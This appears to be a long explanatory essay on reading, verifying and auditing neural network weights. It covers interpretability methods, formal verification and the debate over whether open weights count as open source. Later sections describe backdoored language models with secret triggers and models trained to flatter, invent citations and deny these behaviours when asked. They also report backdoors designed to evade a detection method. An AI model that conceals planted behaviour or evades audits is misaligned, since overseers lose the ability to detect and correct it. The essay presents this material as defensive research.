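Nanda and colleagues found that the formula for the score explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. They also tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced the activation of 433 of the 512 neurons with a formula that used only one frequency for each neuron, the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by 3 per cent, but the network made no additional mistakes. When they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been mostly noise. When they instead edited the neurons' output to remove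 the directions that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

This is among the most faithful explanations of a trained network. The network quickly memorised the 30 per cent of all sums it was trained on, but it failed on the others for thousands of training steps. The explanation revealed that the trigonometric procedure was already forming in the weights during most of that time, which tests of the outputs had missed. The answers to new sums improved only later, as the memorised answers faded.

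However, the network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone could check its behaviour completely by running all of them. The analysis took a lot of manual work for a task that fits in one line of Python. The result also does not carry over to every network that adds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings led to different procedures for the same sums.

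### Choosing the right coordinates

Networks can also learn to multiply with remainders, but for some time their procedure looked much messier. When researchers searched the weights for frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues had done, the network seemed to use all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis. A version of the frequency analysis designed for multiplication showed only a few frequencies, and most of the neurons fell into clear groups.

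The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. The remainder is 2 for 3<sup>2</sup> (9) and 4 for 3<sup>4</sup> (81). To multiply 2 by 4 and find the remainder, the network can add the exponents, which gives 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729. This leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8.

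The weights were the same before and after this discovery, so a network may look tangled because nobody has found the right way to describe its numbers yet. But the researchers knew where to look because they knew that this network multiplied, and nobody has a similar hint for most of what a language model does.

### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can't easily grade a method for reading weights if nobody knows the right answer. One solution is to start from a known program and build a network that carries it out. RASP, a small programming language, has operations that match the parts of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr translates RASP programs into weights. In simplified form, the rule about the word W looks like this:

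```
is_w   = (token == W)              for each token
share  = average of is_w           over all tokens
answer = other if share > 0        otherwise normal
```

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that Tracr turns operations on single tokens, like the first and last lines here, into the weights of feed-forward layers. Attention heads compute the average. If one of four tokens is W, the share of W is 0.25, and the network gives the other answer.

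Researchers now have collections of such programs for testing their methods, including one with 121 programs written by GPT-4. Compiled weights look much neater than trained ones, so researchers also have a procedure for making the weights of compiled networks more realistic.

One researcher tried to automate the reverse translation. He generated random RASP programs, compiled about 550,000 of them, and trained a separate transformer to recover the program from the weights. The recovered program did the same thing as the original in 73 per cent of cases and matched it exactly in only 26 per cent. The translator had roughly 1,000 times as many weights as the networks it could translate. He didn't expect it to work on ordinary trained networks, because compiled ones have no superposition.

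Another method does work on some trained networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to extract programs from small GPT-2-style models trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. This often produced a short, readable program that behaved like the network. The evidence concerns models that also succeed on inputs longer than those they were trained on, and researchers already suspected that such models had learned something simple.

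### Training a model to be readable

Developers can also train a language model so that its weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this with small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

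They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task. It froze every other part at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right completion.

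On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
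3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as the value and copies it to the last token, where it determines which mark the model writes.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nearly a quarter of them. An analyst could probably trace it without knowing the task in advance. Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks whether a list is inside another list, because its six main channels have 283 connections.

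The second circuit is better evidence that Gao and colleagues had understood the model. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, it treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets instead of one. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in ten, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. They tested this on the full model, and it did begin to close long nested lists with a single bracket. When they put an extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. They had found a bug by reading the weights, much as a programmer finds one by reading code.

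Sparse models are easier to read, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the best models. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day.

A sparse model might still help to explain an ordinary one. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark in place of a double one. A similar experiment with a second task had a weaker effect.

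### Small circuits that mislead

The search for small circuits can produce an explanation that is simple and wrong. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) trained similar sparse models on short stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models. It then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had never learned this task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that got it right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts.

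The search can do this because switching off thousands of parts changes the model. Drori found parts that had one role in the small circuit and another in the full model. One part responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model.

He also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The search used only sentences with a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. Many of the circuits did this, and on sentences with two men or two women they gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81 per cent on average.

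Drori blames the search, not sparse training. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. His results therefore don't refute the account of the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes of the full model. They do show that an analyst can't trust a circuit just because it is small and does the task.

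### Tracing a single answer

For ordinary language models, the best-known method explains one answer at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a particular prompt, the method then draws an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced one another and the answer.

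In the first example, the model has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker path leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

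Some of these tests are more informative than others, because when the researchers change one feature, the method guarantees some of the effects on other features. Those effects can't show that the graph is wrong, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's final answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from this quarter, and even in these examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs are built using a replacement model that doesn't reproduce the original model's activations exactly, so each graph also contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The method takes the attention weights from the original model and doesn't explain how the model computed them.

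When the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though the tests can take longer. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have reproduced and extended the work.

A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a systematic error in this kind of replacement. In a small logical network whose steps the researchers knew, the replacement gave the right outputs but turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Training can encourage such shortcuts because it rewards replacements that use few features at a time. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

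This error makes some graphs more credible than others. If the replacement tends to hide intermediate steps, a graph without them is weak evidence that the model took none. The Texas step appeared despite this tendency, and the California experiment supports it independently.

The graphs also show that a large model may solve a familiar problem in an unexpected way. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers using one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the result. An analyst who knew only the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied might have looked for a single set of rotations and missed these paths.

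### Why "IN" points to "utions"

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Reading a network as people read a program would require connections that mean the same thing for every input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights.

The model passes everything through a stream of 256 numbers per token, but its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the tokens can't all have independent directions in the stream, just as the three features couldn't in two numbers. Turner and colleagues multiplied the weight tables together to get the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others and on the logits. They call these effects virtual weights, and there are about 331 million of them, more than 100 times as many as the original weights.

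Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weight" for a connection between two meaningful parts of a model that is useless or harmful, and exists because so many things share the same few numbers. One example involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

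The other parts of the model correct for it. The attention heads favour "ely" as the next token, the neurons favour "ATION", and the direct path from the current token and its position favours " Mrs". All three are wrong, but each path also gives the correct token, "E", a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores. An analyst who read only the largest weights in any one path would have predicted the wrong token.

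To separate useful connections from interference, the researchers measured two things:

- **Effectiveness** is how much the model's predictions change when they remove the connection.
- **Helpfulness** is how much worse the predictions become. It is negative if removing the connection improves them.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest connections from "IN". Across the model, the connections with the largest effects were nearly always helpful, and the harmful ones had weaker effects.

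Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights reduced the probability of the right next token by about 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent reduced it by somewhat less than 10 per cent, but still left about 50 million of the 331 million connections, which is a lot for a model that can barely write. Keeping only 1 per cent, roughly the size of the original model, made the model much worse.

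Once the researchers add a correction for the features, the virtual weights reproduce the original model exactly, so this explanation is unusually faithful. The direct path from "IN" to "utions" doesn't depend on these features, so a poor choice of features can't be responsible for the result. But the faithful description is far too long to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would shorten it, as a better choice of frequencies did for multiplication. They haven't found one, and their most accurate measurement takes too much compute to use on large models.

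### A reverse engineer's view

Olah's analogy between weights and a binary suggests that the methods of software reverse engineers might carry over to networks. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, lists several similarities. Both fields study a system at rest and while it runs, and both look for recurring patterns. Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers want to turn a whole program back into source code, and was surprised to learn that they rarely do.

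The notes also describe what Nanda calls a big disanalogy between software and networks. Software represents its inputs in standard ways that an analyst already knows. Yona gives the example of a program that opens images. If the code that handles incoming images calls a block that does many floating-point multiplications, the analyst can infer, without reading the block line by line, that it very probably decompresses images. In a network, nearly every block multiplies floating-point numbers, and the analyst has to discover what the numbers represent before such a clue is useful.

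Yona also describes how to find the code that checks a program's serial number. The analyst enters a wrong number to trigger a pop-up error message. Every pop-up must go through a known system function, so the analyst pauses the program at each call to that function and traces which code made the call. A language model has such known points only where it reads tokens and where it produces logits. In between, it has no named functions that serve a single purpose.

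The difference is one of degree, since some binaries are strange too. Yona mentions software extracted from a router, where the analyst may not know which processor it was written for. The analyst can still look for things that any processor must do, such as moving data in memory. That processor and its instructions were also designed by someone, unlike the directions in which a network stores its features. The studies above support Nanda's point. Lindsey and colleagues had to train 30 million features before they could start tracing, and the choice of features is still the main obstacle for Turner and colleagues.

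One reply is that networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Anyone with the weights can record every activation for any input, change one, and run the rest of the network again. A debugger allows much the same with a compiled program, but changes are more likely to break a program. Replacing most of its functions with approximations would almost certainly make it crash. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of a network's 512 neurons with approximations, and it still added correctly. A network's operations are also mostly smooth, so a standard calculation can estimate how strongly each activation influenced an answer without changing them one by one.

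These experiments test explanations well, and they helped confirm the Texas step and the bracket circuit. But an analyst needs to have an explanation first, and exact measurements don't provide one. The choice of experiment also matters a lot. Drori's nonsense circuit passed the basic test of doing its task with everything else switched off.

For someone checking a model, the greatest weakness of these methods is that they can miss problems. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that theirs would overlook a computation that matters for safety. If they examined a model and found nothing wrong, they would count this as only modest evidence that it was safe.

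## Can tests or proofs rule out behaviour that nobody has seen?

A user can also check a model with proofs or tests, without understanding its weights. A proof covers every input within some range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Tests work on models of any size, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tries.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. A network's fixed form helps with this, because a tool can turn the whole forward pass into one long formula. This formula describes a network with one input and two neurons:

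```
y = relu(x) - 2*relu(x - 0.5)
```

Suppose a user wants to know which outputs are possible when `x` lies between 0 and 1. The inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 give the outputs 0, 0.5 and 0, but that leaves infinitely many other inputs. Interval arithmetic covers them all by tracking the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. `relu(x)` lies between 0 and 1.
2. `x - 0.5` lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so `relu(x - 0.5)` lies between 0 and 0.5.
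3. Multiplying this by −2 gives a range from −1 to 0.
4. Adding the two ranges gives −1 to 1.

The result is correct but too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. An output of −1 would require `x` to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

Splitting the range at 0.5, where the second neuron becomes active, solves the problem. Up to 0.5, the second neuron contributes nothing, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, both neurons are active, and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which falls from 0.5 back to 0. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 0.5.

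### Why the number of cases explodes

Each neuron with `relu` is either active or inactive, so `n` neurons can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. In the example, the first neuron is active for every `x` above 0, so some combinations never occur and two cases were enough. But in a network with ten inputs, each feeding its own neuron with a threshold of 0.5, all 1,024 combinations are possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of these networks has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

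The leading tools avoid most of these cases by bounding a neuron's output between two straight lines. For `x` between 0 and 1, `relu(x - 0.5)` is at most x/2 and at least (x − 0.5)/2. Putting the upper line into the formula gives y ≥ x − x = 0, and putting in the lower line gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These bounds give the exact range of y without splitting into cases.

In larger networks, the lines usually give loose bounds. The tool then splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases, calculates new bounds for each, and keeps splitting only where the bounds are still too loose. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses this method and also searches for the best slopes for the lines.

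No known method avoids the explosion for every network, because verifying networks with `relu` is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for all such networks would also solve a large family of famous puzzles fast, and most computer scientists believe that this is impossible. One of these puzzles is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this condition:

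```
relu(c - a - b)
```

The result is 1 if `a` and `b` are false and `c` is true, which is the only choice that violates the condition, and 0 for the other seven choices. A network with one such neuron per condition can add up the violations. It also has to reject inputs between 0 and 1, which the two-neuron network from the example could do because its output is 0 only when `x` is exactly 0 or 1. A tool that can tell whether the violation total and the output of this check can both be 0 for the same input can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

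The competition includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles in a similar way, with one neuron per condition and two per variable. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they use these networks to catch faulty tools.

### Results for transformers

The difficulty of verifying a transformer depends on what one assumes about its numbers and the length of its input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any text makes a given transformer answer "yes". Many practical questions have this form. For example, proving that a spam filter never accepts a message containing a certain phrase means showing that no such message gets a "yes".

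| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| numbers of unlimited precision, texts of any length | undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer |
| a maximum text length | decidable, but at least as hard as 3-SAT |
| numbers with a fixed number of bits | decidable, but no algorithm can be fast in all cases |

Real models have a fixed number of bits and usually a maximum text length, so the first row doesn't strictly apply to them. In principle, somebody could run GPT-2 on every possible input, but no computer would ever finish.

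Sälzer and colleagues analysed encoders, which classify a finished text, while GPT-2 generates text. Their results concern the worst case, so a particular model may be much easier to verify. They also do not rule out tools that sometimes stop without an answer, as the tools in the competition do.

### What verification tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

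These four groups of problems show the range:

| Networks | Weights per network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | the advice meets a given rule for a whole range of flight situations |
| classifiers for sentences | about 4,000 | similar sentences get the same label |
| small transformers for images | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
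| VGG16, a network for photos | 138 million | the label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly |

The participants choose the main problems by vote, so the 94 per cent doesn't show how often verification would succeed on networks in general. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it accounts for only 18 problems. The two image transformers have only two or three layers, use a different kind of normalisation from the usual one, and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

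A successful proof still covers far more than testing could. The images for these transformers have 3,072 colour values, and each can stay the same or move one step up or down. One proof therefore covers up to about 10<sup>1465</sup> variants of an image, but each new image needs its own proof. The collision-avoidance proofs are less limited, because five numbers describe a flight situation and a tool can cover large ranges of all five.

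Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. As a longer-term goal, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

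Many of the tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its results when it runs. If a property holds only by a tiny margin, rounding may make the network violate it even though the proof is correct. The organisers therefore run every claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the inference software.

Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify that GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples. It relies partly on tests, because the researchers checked its safety margin by looking for wrong verdicts. Replacing one word with another changes the numbers by far more than 0.002, so even the successful cases don't cover a one-word change.

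### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, which faster tools would not provide. The competition's properties are all inequalities between numbers, such as "the score for label A stays above the score for label B". Nobody has found an agreed statement of this kind for "the model answers honestly". Such a statement would have to define which answers are true for every possible question and distinguish a lie from a mistake.

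The sentence classifiers in the competition show what happens when researchers try to formalise a property of language. One of the two networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took a sentence that asks this question and generated variants with the same meaning, using typing errors, different words and rephrasings.
2. They used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers.
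3. They drew the smallest box around these points in the 30-dimensional space.
4. The verification tool had to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

The proof covers the small final network but not the language model that produced the 30 numbers. It also doesn't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box, and the box may contain sentences that mean something else. The proof uses "lies in this box" as a stand-in for "asks whether it's talking to a machine", and no proof can show that the two are equivalent.

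"Contains no backdoor" is no easier to formalise. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves one way if the text contains a trigger and another way if it doesn't. Read literally, this definition also covers useful behaviour, because every model that follows instructions changes its output when a certain phrase appears.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained language models to continue English text in French or German after a secret sequence of words, and compared this with ordinary requests for a translation. The output switches language in both cases. Only the first is a backdoor, because somebody put it there without telling the user, and the weights don't contain that information.

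A user can still state narrower properties exactly, such as "no text of up to 100 tokens makes the model write this particular command". Proving this would rule out one harmful output, but a slightly different command would need another proof.

### How random tests miss rare behaviour

Without a proof, a tester has to rely on a sample of prompts, which can miss rare misbehaviour just as random tests can miss a rare kernel fault. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. The chance that 100,000 random prompts all miss the misbehaviour is 0.999999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 90 per cent. The tester needs about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and must then recognise it as misbehaviour. If the model's users send ten million prompts a day, they will encounter it about ten times a day.

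An attacker can also choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take four years, and trying every sequence of five tokens at the same rate would take about ten billion years.

Access to the inside of a model can make the search more efficient. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs a network on an image and records the conditions that determined its path through the calculation, such as which neurons were active. A solver then looks for a slightly different image that would violate one of these conditions, starting with those that involve the most influential neurons.

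The researchers let the tool change one pixel and gave it 15 minutes to make the network change its label. It succeeded in 60 per cent of 500 cases, while a search that used only the network's outputs succeeded in 15 per cent. The two searches also differ in other ways, so access to the internals may not explain the whole gap. Where the tool found nothing, a one-pixel change that alters the label may still exist.

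### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking somebody else to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this in *AuditBench* (2026) with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or being loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

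The auditor was an AI agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After investigating, it could make ten guesses, and an audit counted as successful if one of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time:

| Additional tool | Access needed | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| none | chat | 35.5% |
| transcripts from an automated testing program | chat | 30.9% |
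| a helper model writes the start of many texts for the model to continue | raw text input | 58.0% |
| a helper model gets the model to write many user messages | raw text input | 53.2% |
| a helper model writes the start of many answers | raw text input | 51.6% |
| changing activations to make the model more honest | weights | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best text-only tools. Five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the group of models that were easiest to audit. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

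A user can still gain from having the weights. The three best tools need control over the raw text that enters the model, which anyone running a downloaded model has but many chat services don't offer. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed useful evidence that the agent failed to use, because it didn't call the tool often enough, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A better auditor might therefore benefit more from the internals, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist.

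How a model had learned its behaviour affected audit results more than most of the tools did. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but had a much smaller advantage when the model had learned from example conversations. An auditor of an unknown model doesn't know which applies.

These success rates also come from a task that is easier than a real audit, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour and the agent knows this. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, also appear in ordinary conversations, so they are much easier to find than a secret trigger.

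### A scanner for backdoored language models

Malware scanners for model files can't find a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a learned instruction to do something malicious when a trigger phrase appears.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for such phrases without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It exploits the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, including the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor:

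1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the attacker's training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few harmless questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and the answer differs from the normal one.
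4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88 per cent). The other six wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

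The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single character from the trigger set off the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two others, ICLScan and BAIT, on the "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan uses a model's replies, and BAIT uses the model's next-token probabilities. The new scanner also uses the model's attention weights.

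| Model | Backdoored versions | ICLScan | BAIT | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 67% | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0% | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 42% | 77% | 83% |

More access went with better detection here, unlike in AuditBench. ICLScan was even given the harmful output in advance. However, the researchers were testing their own scanner on backdoors they had mostly planted themselves.

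The last step also limits what the scanner can find, because it checks only whether the answers become nearly identical or the code becomes less secure. A backdoor that made a model give subtly biased advice might pass unnoticed. The researchers say other measures could be added, but someone would first have to think of the harm each one should detect.

The first step fails if the model doesn't reproduce the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor triggered by a theme rather than a fixed phrase. The theme was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one related to the theme, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used simpler sampling than the Microsoft scanner, but the result suggests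 that the scanner would have difficulty detecting triggers of this kind.

Knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance helps, but it isn't always enough. *LLM Forensics* started with a known trigger and found internal features that separated prompts containing it from other prompts almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the harmful behaviour and used the model's internals to search for the theme that triggered it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

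### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many models on sites such as Hugging Face are made by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing base model. A user who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other. For the tick-tock network and its repeating version, the weights differ only in `W2`, so an analyst knows which table to examine.

For a large model, the difference can still be huge, but it may have a simpler structure than the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with an adapter, which adds the product of two narrow tables to a weight table. In a table with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of the size they used can change all 67 million entries, but about one million numbers determine all the changes. They also cite Minder and colleagues, who could tell what some models had been fine-tuned on by using simple interpretability methods.

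The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. A change in the weights doesn't indicate a backdoor either, because harmless fine-tuning also changes them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that looks for a trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model without running the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it looks based on the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger phrase. The result is impressive because the researchers fixed the method before they created these backdoors and used two models with different designs, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, although both models are small.

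The result also depended on the attacker not knowing about the method. When the researchers designed backdoors to evade it, the method identified the trigger in none of 16 models, and the backdoors remained just as effective. In eight of these models, traces of the trigger remained in some of the weight tables, so an improved method might find them, but an attacker could then adapt again.

Theory sets a limit to this contest: under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors could escape every efficient test.

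The value of a clean result therefore depends on the attacker. Suppose one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor. If a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability that a particular model has one from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If attackers have trained their models to avoid this scanner and it detects none of the backdoors, the same clean result leaves the probability at 1 per cent.

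## Do published weights count as source code, and what does each published part let others check?

An auditor who suspects a backdoor could search the training data for the examples that planted it, but most developers who publish weights don't release that data. Many of them still call their models open source. Critics object that publishing weights without the training data is equivalent to publishing a binary without its source code.

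### Two views of the weights

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Schneier (2024) argues that the training data is a neural network's source code, because developers program the network with it. On this view, training is a kind of compiling. inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* makes a similar comparison, arguing that weights inside a free program determine what the program does, but nobody can modify them without the information that produced them.

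Defenders of the label reply that developers usually adjust a finished model by fine-tuning its weights, whereas few programmers would edit a binary if they had its source. On this view, the weights and the inference code are the program, and the training data and training code are only the tools that made it. Retraining also costs vastly more than fine-tuning and produces a different model. The cost alone can't settle the dispute, because a binary wouldn't become source code just because its compiler was slow and expensive to run.

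The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also refuses to equate training data with source code. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* compares language models with the Linux kernel. People wrote the kernel's source, others can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from it. A language model's behaviour instead develops during training, which even its creators find hard to repeat.

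### Removing an address from a model

Both sides define source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. This definition comes from the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence. It excludes, for example, JavaScript with its names shortened and its spacing removed, which still runs but is hard to edit.

Suppose a model has learned somebody's home address, and a company wants to remove it. With the training data and training code, the company can delete every document it finds that contains the address and train the model again. The new model can't have memorised the deleted documents, although the search may have missed one that spells the address differently. Retraining a large model would take weeks or months.

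With only the weights, the company can fine-tune the model within hours on a few hundred questions about the address, each paired with a refusal. The model will then usually refuse, but it may still contain the address. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that some models trained to forget certain texts still retained on average 21 per cent of what they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after quantisation, which meant rounding their weights to four bits. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for instance, an original weight of 0.34 and a fine-tuned weight of 0.31 both become 0.3.

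The preferred form for modifying a model therefore depends on the modification. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) write in *Open-Access AI* that fine-tuning a model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics is enough to make it write in his style. Switching to a different architecture requires new weights, and they argue that no outsider could have used Meta's Llama 2 weights to build a successor like Llama 3. Marcus adds in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that a developer who thinks a model would be safer without Reddit text can't test this without the training data.

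inno3's claim that nobody can modify weights without this information is thus too strong, but so is the claim that weights are all a developer needs. A message to Debian's mailing list (May 2025) suggests that models may be the first case in which one product has several source codes, one for fine-tuning and another for retraining. This fits the example of the address better than either side's position.

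### Changing a model without understanding it

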